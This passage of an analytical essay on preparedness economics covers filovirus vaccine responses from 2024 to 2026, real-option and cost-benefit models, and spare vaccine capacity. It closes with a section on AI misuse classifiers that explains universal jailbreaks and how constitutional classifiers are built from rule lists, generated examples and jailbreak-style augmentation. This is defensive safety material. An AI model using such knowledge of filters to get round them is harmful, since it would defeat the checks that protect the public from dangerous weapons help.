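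General tools also fail when they take too long to adapt. Inhaled anthrax can kill within days of the first symptoms, so a laboratory that needed three months to design an antitoxin would save nobody in the first attack. For threats this fast, a stockpile for the specific threat may be worth buying even if m is small. The case for buying one is strongest when the threat is severe and no ordinary market supplies the product.

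AI emergencies seem to have a similar split. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. They treat the numbers as illustrative because they assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of a planned 65 capabilities.

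A vaccine can also match a threat only partly, as with Ervebo, which was made for a different Ebola virus from the one behind the 2026 outbreak. The US government had paid for Jynneos, a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. The government once held about 20 million doses, but most had expired by the time mpox spread worldwide in May 2022, and only about 2,400 usable doses were on hand in the country.

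## How the system performed in outbreaks from 2024 to 2026

Three outbreaks since 2024 have tested these preparations against filoviruses, the virus family that includes Ebola. In Rwanda and Uganda, health workers could use an investigational reserve, a stock of unlicensed vaccine that developers make in advance so that a trial can start as soon as an outbreak begins. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), nobody had stored a vaccine that matched the virus.

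Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, is a useful baseline. It caused 164 cases and 77 deaths (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026, *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty*). Developers sent three candidate vaccines, but they arrived about 80 days after the government declared the outbreak. By then it was too late to start vaccinating, according to *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases*.

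The table compares the three later responses, counting days from each government's declaration.

| | Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 27 September | 30 January | 15 May |
| Arrival of vaccine | Day 8 | Already in the country | About day 100, for another Ebola virus |
| First vaccination in a local trial | Day 9 | Day 4 | October (day 139 or later); day 199 for a matched vaccine |
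| Start of efficacy trial | Never | Day 4 | October |
| People in the trial | About 1,700 | More than 130 | Contacts of cases, in four groups by early November |
| Cases | 66 | 14 | More than 12,100 by 30 November |
| Efficacy result | None | None reported | Due in early 2027 |

### Marburg virus in Rwanda

Marburg virus causes a severe fever similar to Ebola and has no licensed vaccine. Rwanda contacted CEPI and the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit developer, on 26 September 2024, the day before it declared the outbreak. The Sabin Vaccine Institute's *10 Days From Marburg Outbreak Declaration to Vaccination* reports that the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government health agency, submitted a trial plan on 2 October and that national committees approved it the next day. About 700 doses arrived on 5 October, and health workers received the first of them on 6 October, nine days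 after the declaration, or ten by Sabin's count, which includes the first day.

Sabin was already running mid-stage trials of the Marburg vaccine in Kenya and Uganda, so it had a trial protocol to adapt, and its manufacturer had doses ready to pack. The first shipment arrived 70 days sooner than one did in Uganda's 2022 outbreak. Within a week, health workers had given 620 of the 700 doses, according to the Rwanda Ministry of Health's *Marburg Virus Response*.

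About 1,700 people eventually received the vaccine, and there was no comparison group. According to the Sabin Vaccine Institute's *Q&A*, Rwanda's leaders chose this design because the virus was killing health workers. The government planned a second stage to measure efficacy. It would have enrolled about 1,000 people, including mine workers, and delayed the dose by 21 days for a randomly chosen half. The outbreak was subsiding by the time this stage could start, and the 1,000 doses sent for it went into storage.

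Only 23% of the patients died, a low rate for Marburg, but this is weak evidence that the vaccine worked. *Targeted Medical Interventions for the Prevention and Treatment of Viral Hemorrhagic Fever*, a review, notes that researchers did not directly assess the vaccine's effect on transmission. It reports that 3 of the 52 patients who received the antiviral drug remdesivir died, compared with 12 of the 14 who did not. This difference probably exaggerates the drug's effect, because some patients may have died before anyone could treat them.

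Vaccinating every health worker at once was a reasonable choice for Rwanda, but it means the next country with an outbreak still won't know whether the vaccine works. In 2026 the Sabin Vaccine Institute was still early in planning a late-stage trial.

### Sudan virus in Uganda

Uganda started faster because it had kept what was left of the failed 2022 effort. Some 2,000 vials of a vaccine from IAVI, a non-profit developer, had been sitting in cold storage in the country since then, as Gupta (2025), in *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak*, describes. The trial's investigators give a day-by-day account in Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026), *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus*:

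| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Uganda declares the outbreak, and the team calls up staff it trained in 2022 |
| 31 January | Ethics committees and regulators clear the trial, while staff take refresher training |
| 1 February | Teams set up cold storage in the field and rehearse |
| 2 February | The national medical store releases the vaccine |
| 3 February | The first participant joins |

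Regulators could decide in a day because they had approved the same protocol in 2022 and the investigators had kept it up to date. The manufacturer checked the temperature logs to confirm that the old doses were still good. Makerere University's Lung Institute, which ran the trial, paid the first bills while the sponsors processed their funding, as they had agreed beforehand. By the fourth day the institute could deploy up to 100 trained people.

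The trial used ring vaccination. For each confirmed case, staff listed the patient's contacts from the previous 21 days. They then randomly assigned the whole group, or ring, to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later, according to Global Health NOW's *Launching vaccine trial during Ebola outbreak* (2025). If the vaccine works, fewer people should fall ill in the rings vaccinated first.

The outbreak ended after 14 cases and four deaths. The investigators had formed 17 rings with just over 130 volunteers, too few to measure efficacy. Suppose that 2% of unvaccinated contacts fall ill and that each half of the trial has 65 people (both figures are invented). Even with a useless vaccine, the vaccinated half would then have no cases 27% of the time (0.98^65 ≈ 0.27). The trial would need at least 183 people in that half to bring the chance below 2.5%, and more in practice because people in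 one ring share the same exposure. Ugwu and colleagues conclude that starting trials only once an outbreak begins can be fast without producing lasting evidence.

In both Rwanda and Uganda, stored doses and approved protocols cut the start-up time for trials from months to days, but health workers contained the outbreaks too quickly for the trials to finish. Repeating the trial across several outbreaks and pooling the results would help if countries agreed on a common protocol.

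### The first 80 days of the Bundibugyo response

Scientists first identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and it had caused only two outbreaks before 2026. Ugwu and colleagues argue that this rarity became self-reinforcing, since companies saw little demand for a vaccine and each new outbreak began without one. The virus's surface protein also shares only about 65% of its amino acids with that of Ebola virus, which the licensed vaccine Ervebo targets. When the 2026 outbreak began, no Bundibugyo vaccine had reached a human trial.

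WHO received the first case reports around 5 May and declared an international emergency on 17 May. In Lurie and Kelland (2026), *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, two CEPI staff describe the response. Within three days CEPI activated six networks of partners it had arranged in advance, covering laboratories, animal testing, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical trials and regulation. Within two weeks it had signed contracts with three developers. Once the Serum Institute of India had the starting materials, it took 14 days to make the active ingredient for trials of Oxford's ChAdOx1 vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose 80 days after the first reported case, which would be about 24 July. (Others date the start of the Oxford trial to 13 July, possibly counting from recruitment.) In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, this took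 more than twice as long.

Oxford dosed its first volunteer about a month faster in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak than it did for COVID-19 in 2020, when it took 114 days from the first report to WHO. Moderna was slower, taking 76 days in 2020 and about 91 in 2026, when it dosed its first volunteers in Canada in early August. One likely reason is that the MERS research gave Moderna a head start in 2020 that it lacked for Bundibugyo.

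Some of the networks were activated quickly but still had gaps, which could be fixed without new science. CEPI reports that its laboratories had tests, reagents and blood samples from survivors, but lost time arranging to send samples across borders because no one had negotiated the agreements beforehand. Its animal-testing network had too little capacity at first and needed new partners.

### From first dose to efficacy trial

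Oxford's vaccine took about 129 days to get from its first volunteer to an efficacy trial in the DRC, longer than all the earlier steps combined. The 100-day schedule relies on human data from a prototype, and none existed for Bundibugyo. WHO's advisers therefore had to wait for early trial results, and they recommended the vaccine in the first week of November. The DRC's regulator then had to approve it, and the first participants received it on 30 November. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, so supply was not the obstacle.

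Ervebo was also slow to reach a trial, even though it was already licensed and stockpiled. WHO's advisers did not prioritise it in May. They changed their minds on 31 July, after new data suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). In August CEPI began funding four studies of whether existing Ebola vaccines produce antibodies that recognise the Bundibugyo virus. Laboratories could probably have done much of this work on stored blood years earlier, at little cost, and the advisers might then have prioritised Ervebo in May.

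The first Ervebo doses reached the DRC in late August. Of the 70,000 doses the country was due to receive, 20,000 were for a trial and 50,000 for health workers. According to CEPI, partners were then still writing the trial protocol and planning their submissions to regulators. In Uganda a year earlier, the protocol and submissions were ready on the first day. The DRC trial was harder to design because it had to include several vaccines and run in a war zone, but the difference of a month or more is still striking.

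The trial, called Tumaini (Swahili for "hope"), began in October. It offers vaccines to rings of contacts around confirmed cases and can add new vaccines as they become ready. The DRC's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead it, with partners including WHO and Doctors Without Borders (MSF). According to a statement carried by allAfrica, four rings were in place in early November and WHO expected results in early 2027. On 3 December, Radio Santa Cruz's *WHO welcomes Ebola vaccine efficacy trial in the DRC* reported that Moderna's vaccine was due to join "in the coming days".

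Even if results came on 1 January, that would be 229 days after the emergency declaration. CEPI's slowest case allows only 200 to 230 days, including authorisation.

Treatments moved faster than vaccines. A WHO-sponsored trial of remdesivir and an antibody treatment, MBP134, started in July and enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the declaration. IPPS calls it the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments so far. Developers had designed MBP134 to work against several Ebola viruses, so nobody had to predict Bundibugyo in particular. Treatment trials also enrol people who are already sick, so investigators do not have to trace contacts and wait to see who falls ill.

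### Detection, contact tracing and security

Genetic sequencing suggests that the virus had been spreading since mid-February, three months before the declaration, according to The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The panel is an international group of former leaders and health experts that first reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19. CEPI puts the delay between the first case and the report to WHO at under two weeks. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless CEPI counted from the first case that doctors later identified. If the sequencing is right, the virus spread for almost as long as the 100-day target before the declaration.

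One cause was a gap in testing. GeneXpert, the most widely used frontline test, detects Ebola virus but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026). WHO did not list a test specific to Bundibugyo for emergency use until 2 July, seven weeks after the declaration. A suitable test already in clinics would have revealed the outbreak earlier, and every later step of the response depended on detecting it.

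Late detection left health workers tracing contacts in an outbreak that was already large:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | More than 5,500 | More than 2,640 |
| 13 September | More than 7,200 | More than 3,500 |
| 7 November | Nearly 11,000 | More than 5,300 |
| 30 November | More than 12,100 | Nearly 6,000 |

By these figures, confirmed cases rose by about 77 a day in late August and early September but only about 50 a day in November. The epidemic may have been slowing before any matched vaccine arrived, or testing may have fallen behind. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, estimated in August that the true scale could be three times the confirmed figure.

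Ring vaccination depends on knowing who the contacts are. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) reported in December that new cases were still appearing in people whom nobody was monitoring. Most of the deaths reported by August had happened outside treatment centres. If tracers reached only 40% of the people who would go on to catch the virus, a vaccine that protects 90% of those who receive it in time would directly prevent at most 36% of cases.

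More than 100 armed groups operate in the region. Some health workers have been attacked and others have gone unpaid, problems that protocols and stored doses do not address.

### Where the money went

Within two weeks of the emergency declaration, CEPI committed more than $60 million in at-risk funding to vaccine developers, meaning that it committed the money before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. It had no such money ready for the later stages. By day 100 it was asking donors for another $128 million and warning that without it, late-stage trials would face "life-threatening delays" (Lurie and Kelland). The number of outside donors to its Bundibugyo programme rose from two in late August to five by the end of November, but this does not mean the funding gap has closed.

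Some trial-readiness work also started late. In mid-September, four months into the outbreak, CEPI awarded $3.9 million to model, among other things, how many doses ring vaccination would need and whether trials were feasible, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Research was nevertheless the best-funded part of the response that The Independent Panel examined. The panel compared the budgets in the joint WHO and Africa CDC plan with what donors had paid out by 23 August.

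| Part of the plan | Budget, $ million | Paid out, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and access to vaccines, treatments and tests | 67.7 | 80.2 | 118% |
| Public information and community engagement | 46.6 | 24.2 | 52% |
| Infection control, sanitation and safe burials | 49.1 | 23.3 | 47% |
| Patient care | 66.5 | 0.8 | 1% |

The tracker omits more than $512 million announced by the United States, some of which may pay for patient care. But missing data are unlikely to fully explain why care's share is only 1%, especially given reports of unpaid staff. CEPI can have a shortfall even though the research budget is overfunded, because the plan ran only to the end of November and taking several vaccines through late-stage trials probably costs more than it allowed.

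### Disagreement over what went wrong

Early in the outbreak, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, said that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely. She blamed a lack of preparation and, to a lesser extent, the conflict and the nature of the disease. In an interview with Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, she called the outbreak a "real-world stress test" of the 100-day goal and rejected the idea that the goal had failed. The record partly supports her, since the steps CEPI had prepared went quickly and nobody had prepared many of the slow ones. But her explanation also supports CEPI's request for funding, and it is hard to disprove because any delay can count as evidence that the world should have prepared more.

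The Independent Panel agrees that the science moved quickly, but its priorities are ceasefires, testing, safe burials, and pay and training for community workers. Uganda's 2025 outbreak supports this emphasis. Health workers stopped it at 14 cases with little more than 130 people in the vaccine trial, some of whom waited three weeks for a dose, so isolation and contact tracing must have been mainly responsible. Lurie and Kelland, who work at CEPI, concede that surveillance, case reporting and contact tracing in the DRC are far from robust enough to support an effective vaccine roll-out. Funding burials and tracing could slow this epidemic within weeks, while funding prototype vaccines would mostly help in the next one.

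Ugwu and colleagues, most of whom work in Uganda, object that outside organisations still control too much of the response. They want East African institutions to keep protocols, trained teams and data agreements ready between outbreaks. They would rather add emergency filovirus capacity to African plants that make other products than build a filovirus vaccine factory, which would stand idle most of the time.

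Access to a successful vaccine is also unsettled. Moderna has promised 500,000 doses at reduced prices for low- and middle-income countries, and Oxford has committed to "affordable supply". Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, has offered up to $40 million for early access to trial doses and later purchases. In August the Independent Panel found no published plan showing who would take each product from trial to delivery and who would pay. MSF, which is helping to run the Tumaini trial, said that prices should cover manufacturing costs plus a reasonable profit and that there must be enough supply for a large outbreak.

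## What readiness is worth if it may never be used

In hindsight, testing Ervebo on stored blood before the Bundibugyo outbreak would have been well worth the money. But at the time, it was one of many small projects a funder could have chosen, and most of the others would have gone unused. Funders therefore have to judge readiness by its average result over many possible futures, including those in which the emergency never comes.

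### Expected value

A readiness programme pays for itself on average if

p × m × D × L > yearly cost,

where p is the chance that the emergency happens in a given year, m is the chance that the preparation fits it, D is the number of days the preparation takes off the response time, and L is the loss that each of those days would have caused.

Suppose p is 2%, m is 50%, the preparation saves 100 days and each day saved is worth €1 billion (all invented figures). The programme is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 × €1 billion, or €1 billion a year. If it costs €200 million a year, it is worth five times its cost, and it would break even if p were 0.4%, or one emergency in 250 years. This break-even figure is often more useful than the expected value, because an official who cannot say whether p is 1% or 3% may still be confident that it is above 0.4%.

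Estimates of L for COVID-19 are far higher than €1 billion. Barnsley and colleagues valued the benefit of a 100-day vaccine at $14.35 trillion, or about $62 billion for each of the 232 days saved. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) calculated that having factories ready three months earlier to make 1.5 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. The second figure is lower partly because it covers only some of the supply.

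Preparation looks cheap even if each day saved is worth $14 billion. With a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, a 50% chance of a match and 226 days saved, it would be worth about $16 billion a year, while CEPI is requesting $500 million a year. But CEPI's budget alone would not save all 226 days, because others would have to fund much of what a 100-day response needs. This estimate also counts every saved day equally, although a day saved at the peak of a wave prevents many more deaths than one saved in a lull.

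### Readiness as an option

The formula compares having a preparation with not having it, but a government can also prepare partly and decide later whether to finish. Economists call this a real option, a right to act later without a duty to do so. It resembles a financial option, whose buyer pays a small premium for the right to buy something later at an agreed price.

Suppose a tool costs 100 to build in full. It is worth 300 if a threat comes and it is ready in time, but only 60 if it is late. The threat has a 20% chance of coming. For 10, a team can do the slow early work now, which lets it wait for the warning before starting the full build and still finish in time.

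| Strategy | Result if the threat comes (20%) | Result if it does not (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 300 − 100 = 200 | −100 | −40 |
| Do nothing until the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 10 for readiness, build only on warning | 300 − 100 − 10 = 190 | −10 | 30 |

A team that does nothing until the warning would finish late and spend 100 on a tool worth 60, so it does better not to build. Readiness is the best choice, even though the team gets nothing for its fee in four cases out of five. Without the fee, the expected value of readiness would be 0.2 × 200 = 40, so 40 is the most the fee is worth paying. EU FAB's yearly fee for reserved doses is a premium of this kind.

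Now suppose the readied tool fits the threat only half the time. If the team can find out whether the tool fits before building, it builds only when the tool fits, and readiness is worth −10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 10. Readiness then breaks even when the tool fits a quarter of the time. If the team has to build without knowing, the tool is worth 150 on average, so readiness is worth −10 + 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 0, and the break-even chance of a fit rises to a half. Finding out early how a new virus behaves is therefore valuable, and it makes less reliable preparations worth buying.

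False alarms also reduce the expected value. If they are as common as real warnings and the team cannot tell the two apart, the team wastes 100 in another 20% of cases, and the expected value falls from 30 to 10. If the team builds in stages and can recognise a false alarm after spending the first 20, the expected value falls only to 26.

### Why uncertainty makes options more valuable

When a company spends money it cannot get back, it also gives up the chance to wait for better information. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that the company should count this loss as part of the cost, so the investment has to be worth clearly more than its price.

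The option is worth more when outcomes are more volatile, meaning more widely spread. Suppose the tool in the example is worth either 600 or nothing, with equal chances, instead of a certain 300, and the team learns which before it builds. A team that has already built everything still gets 300 on average. A team with the option builds only if the tool is worth 600, so readiness is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 50 before the fee, up from 40. The best outcome is now higher, but the team still can't lose more than the fee by holding the option.

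Building too early is expensive because the owner can't recover the full cost. If the owner could sell an unneeded build for the full 100, building now would yield 0.2 × 200 = 40, the same as free readiness, and there would be no reason to pay for readiness. With a fee of 10, readiness is the better choice as long as the resale value is below 87.5. Emergency factories usually sell for much less than that share of their cost, as Emergent's Baltimore plant did.

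### When delay is the wrong lesson

Under this theory, waiting is valuable when the same opportunity will still exist later, but emergencies often remove that opportunity. In the example, a tool worth 300 if it is ready in time is worth only 60 if an unprepared team waits for the warning before building it. Without a cheap form of readiness, building everything now would be better than waiting if the chance of the threat exceeded one in three.

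Harm can also be irreversible, in which case early action keeps options open. Van Wijnbergen (2022) argues in *Lockdowns as options* that because deaths before a vaccine arrives are permanent, lockdowns have an option value while people are still learning when it will come and how well it will work. A government can lift an unnecessary lockdown, though the economic damage may last, but it cannot save people who have already died. Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning still applies, but the irreversible step here is failing to act.

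In *Investment in antiviral drugs*, Attema, Lugnér and Feenstra (2010) valued stockpiles of influenza antivirals as real options and accounted for the buyer's risk aversion. They found that risk aversion makes buyers less inclined to delay, whereas earlier studies of other investments had found the opposite. The likely reason is that an ordinary investment adds to a company's risks, while a stockpile, like insurance, pays off when other things are going badly.

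In the example above, suppose a government values money during a pandemic twice as highly as in a normal year. Building everything now then yields −100 + 0.2 × 2 × 300 = 20, up from −40. Readiness yields 70 and is still the better choice, but a government without the option of readiness would now build everything instead of waiting.

A simpler study, *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, compared buying antivirals with not buying them. It estimated that a stockpile of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) would return more than $3.68 for every dollar spent, and would save the economy money if pandemics came more often than once in 80 years. The study counts at least 31 influenza pandemics in the past 400 years, or about one every 13 years. The result depends on how well the drug works, which researchers still dispute. If the benefits were half as large as the study assumed, the stockpile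 would save money only if pandemics came more often than once in 40 years.

Governments mostly sized their influenza antiviral stockpiles by a rule of thumb, enough to treat about a quarter of the population, according to *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*. Many of these stockpiles are now close to expiry. Governments can decide again how much to buy at each renewal, so a stockpile is less of a long-term commitment than a factory.

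### What spare vaccine capacity would be worth

The most detailed estimate for vaccines is in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023), which compares building spare factories now with expanding production as fast as possible once a pandemic starts.

Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance, or one in 105, of occurring in any year. They started from a record of epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have usable data on deaths and duration. Researchers had already used these 271 to estimate how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones. Glennerster and colleagues combined that pattern with the number of epidemics in the most recent 20 years of the data, when epidemics were unusually infrequent.

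They then valued each death at $1.3 million, the estimated worldwide value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people pay to reduce small risks of dying. They used five past epidemics to estimate lost output and assumed learning losses were proportional to it. The expected loss from all future pandemics came to $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths. The output estimate is the weakest part because it relies on a curve fitted to only five points, but lost output makes up just 16% of the total.

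Glennerster and colleagues estimated the benefits of vaccination by adapting the method of Castillo and colleagues, in which the first doses do the most good. Vaccinating the 13% of people at highest risk removes about 40% of the harm, vaccinating half the population removes about 82%, and vaccinating 70% removes all of it. Glennerster and colleagues then halved the benefits because treatments or contact tracing might prevent some of the harm and some people might refuse the vaccine.

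The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, and would add capacity for 24 billion courses a year. Vaccinating 70% of the world in six months requires capacity for only about 11 billion courses a year, but factories have to start before anyone knows which vaccines work. Glennerster and colleagues assume that, if a type of vaccine succeeds, only 30% of the capacity for that type will already be making a successful product. They assume another 40% could switch within two to six months, and the rest would be useless in that pandemic.

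The extra capacity would bring 70% coverage about seven months sooner. These are the present values, in billions of dollars, up to the end of the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19:

| | With spare capacity | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Expected costs, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net value | 735 | 231 | 504 |

A programme half the size would bring a gain of $303 billion, or 60% of the full gain, so a government that cannot afford the whole plan should still do part of it.

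### How much the result depends on cheap capacity

The cost estimate assumes that drug companies will rent the spare factories between pandemics, covering 70% of the yearly cost. The US manufacturing centres fell far short of this, standing mostly idle between emergencies. Glennerster and colleagues considered cases where rent covered as little as 50% of the cost, but did not test a case with no rental income.

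Their formulas can also be used for a harsher test. Their figures imply a chance of about 1.5% a year of a pandemic severe enough to count, and they discount future money at 4% a year. If a government pays a fee every year until the pandemic comes, those payments are therefore worth about 18 times the yearly fee (1 ÷ (0.04 + 0.015)). The last row of this table replaces their costs with EU FAB's fee of about 49 euro cents per dose. For 24 billion two-dose courses, that would come to roughly $25 billion a year.

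| Cost assumption | Extra expected cost, $ billion | Gain, $ billion | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 70% rental recovery | 35 | 504 | $15 |
| No rental income | about 140 | about 400 | about $4 |
| EU FAB's price, no rental income | about 450 | about 90 | about $1.20 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a programme this large should get a lower price than the EU did for its small reserve. Still, it shows that the programme is worthwhile across a wide range of costs, though its return may be only ordinary.

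The return matters because the money could be spent elsewhere. *Closing the deal* (2026), by REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, argues that official estimates of the return on pandemic preparedness exaggerate both the risk and the economic cost of pandemics, and assume too much about how well preparedness works. REPPARE compares the sums with annual funding for malaria, about $3.9 billion. A malaria programme that returned $5 per dollar would be a worse investment than spare vaccine capacity in the first row of the table, but a better one in the other two rows.

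### Guesses about the worst pandemics

Nobody has enough data to estimate how often catastrophes occur that are worse than any on record. Glennerster and colleagues dealt with this by capping severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The cap has a large effect:

| Cap on severity | Expected loss per year, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Half the 1918 level | 494 |
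| 1918 level (the main estimate) | 712 |
| Twice the 1918 level | 836 |
| No cap below human extinction | 1,486 |

The model uses a generalised Pareto distribution, in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly so. Its shape parameter, which sets how quickly the probability falls as events get larger, is 1.41. When this parameter is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average, because larger disasters do not become rare fast enough to offset their size. The expected loss therefore depends on where the researcher sets the cap.

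The usual reply is that the decision depends only on whether the gain is positive. The gain stayed above $288 billion whichever single assumption Glennerster and colleagues changed within their chosen ranges, and pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they assumed before spare capacity stopped being worth its cost. This supports the reply, but they changed only one assumption at a time. If capacity cost as much as EU FAB's, halving the chance of a pandemic would turn the gain into a loss.

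The case for readiness is much stronger when the preparations are small. Studying Ervebo's effect on Bundibugyo virus would probably have cost a few million dollars, which would have been worthwhile on almost any estimate of the risk. Uncertainty about rare, extreme events matters most for expensive programmes that are close to breaking even.

### Why markets and budgets neglect readiness

Private companies have little reason to build spare capacity. Glennerster and colleagues report that COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Castillo and colleagues estimate that each course of yearly capacity in early 2021 was worth $5,800 to society. A company earns the same price for a dose whether it delivers in March or in September, so it gains little from being fast. Governments also spent little on vaccines compared with what was at stake. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate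 Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of Castillo's co-authors estimates that governments spent trillions of dollars supporting their economies and perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. He also estimates that increasing capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses was worth $2.4 trillion.

Readiness is also hard to defend in a yearly budget. If an emergency has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that it will not happen in ten years (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). A minister who spends €200 million a year preparing for it will probably have spent €2 billion after ten years with nothing visible to show. Whoever cancels the programme gets the savings at once, and the next emergency will most likely come under a different government. BARDA's manufacturing centres lost their funding in this way.

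Estimates have improved, but the Pandemic Fund (2026), which finances preparedness in poorer countries, writes that officials still lack a way to compare investments and connect their choices to a credible return. IPPS warned in January 2026 that the political and economic foundations of preparedness had weakened even as the science advanced.

Defenders of readiness compare it to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The comparison is fair, but it can also protect bad programmes. Unlike an insurance policy, whose terms the homeowner can read, an unused reserve may be useless without anyone knowing. Yearly test batches would help reveal such failures and give the minister a visible result to point to. Multi-year contracts, such as Germany's five-year terms, make cancellation harder, though the US cancellations of 2025 show that a determined government can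 still end them.

Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because a country that builds capacity in advance competes less for supplies during a pandemic, which helps countries that built nothing. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion. A global agreement would do more good, but a rich country would probably lose by waiting for one.

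### Whether readiness encourages risk-taking

People who feel protected may take more risks, an effect economists call moral hazard. Glennerster and colleagues consider whether a shared vaccine reserve that sends doses to the countries with the most cases could lead a government to relax its controls, since more cases would bring it more vaccine. They think the effect would be small because a pandemic does great damage even to a country with vaccines.

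In the earlier example, readiness stops being worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the threat from 20% to at least 35%. The threat causes a loss of 400, and a tool that is ready in time prevents 300 of it. Without readiness, the expected loss is 0.2 × 400 = 80. With readiness, the government pays the fee of 10, and if the threat comes, it also pays 100 to build the tool and suffers the remaining loss of 100. The expected total is 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 at a 20% chance, and it reaches 80 at a 35% chance.

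A vaccine library is unlikely to make natural outbreaks more common, because animal viruses infect people regardless of which vaccines are stored. Protection is more likely to encourage risk-taking when the same people choose the risk and rely on the protection. A laboratory might start more hazardous experiments because a vaccine exists, and an AI company might release a more capable model because it believes it could shut the model down. A regulator could allow the extra risk only after the company has shown in a test that its response works, and could judge the model's danger assuming the response might fail.

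## Misuse safeguards built before an AI model needs them

The AI safeguard most like a vaccine platform is the misuse classifier, a smaller AI model that reads users' requests and a chatbot's answers and blocks dangerous content. Developers can build and test one before any chatbot is dangerous. To cover a new danger, they replace its written list of rules and keep most of the rest of the system.

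Developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people regularly find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to ignore this training. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, are the most worrying kind because making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice would probably need detailed help with most of them.

### From a list of rules to a filter

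*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but allows school chemistry and questions about common medicines.

A language model that has not learned to refuse then writes requests for every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak styles, so that the filter learns to recognise dangerous content in unfamiliar forms. The team mixes in ordinary harmless text and trains a language model to tell harmful text from harmless.

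The finished system has two filters. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the chatbot's answer as it appears, a fragment of a word at a time, and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work.

The list of permitted topics is as important as the list of forbidden ones, because otherwise the filter would learn to block anything that mentions chemicals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a publicly downloadable filter that applies the same idea to a wider range of harms. Its rules list legitimate settings to protect, such as journalism and support for victims, and its developers use them to generate harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

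Most of this work is reusable:

| Part of the system | For a new danger | For a new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| List of rules | Rewrite | Keep |
| Software that generates examples | Keep | Keep |
| Generated examples | Generate again | Keep |
| Ordinary harmless text | Keep, with additions | Keep |
| Trained filter | Retrain | Usually keep |
| Tests by outside attackers | Repeat with new questions | Repeat |

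Sharma and colleagues built one filter from rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a later one from separate rules on chemical weapons. This shows that the method can be reused, but it was a fairly easy test because the first rules already covered chemical weapons. Adapting the method to an unrelated danger, such as cyberattacks, would be harder because attackers and defenders can use the same code.

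Writing the rules also requires expert knowledge of the danger. For biology, Anthropic consulted specialists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Deloitte. For a new danger, finding such people and agreeing on what the filter should block could easily take longer than training it, in which case that work would determine how soon the safeguard was ready.

### How well the filters work

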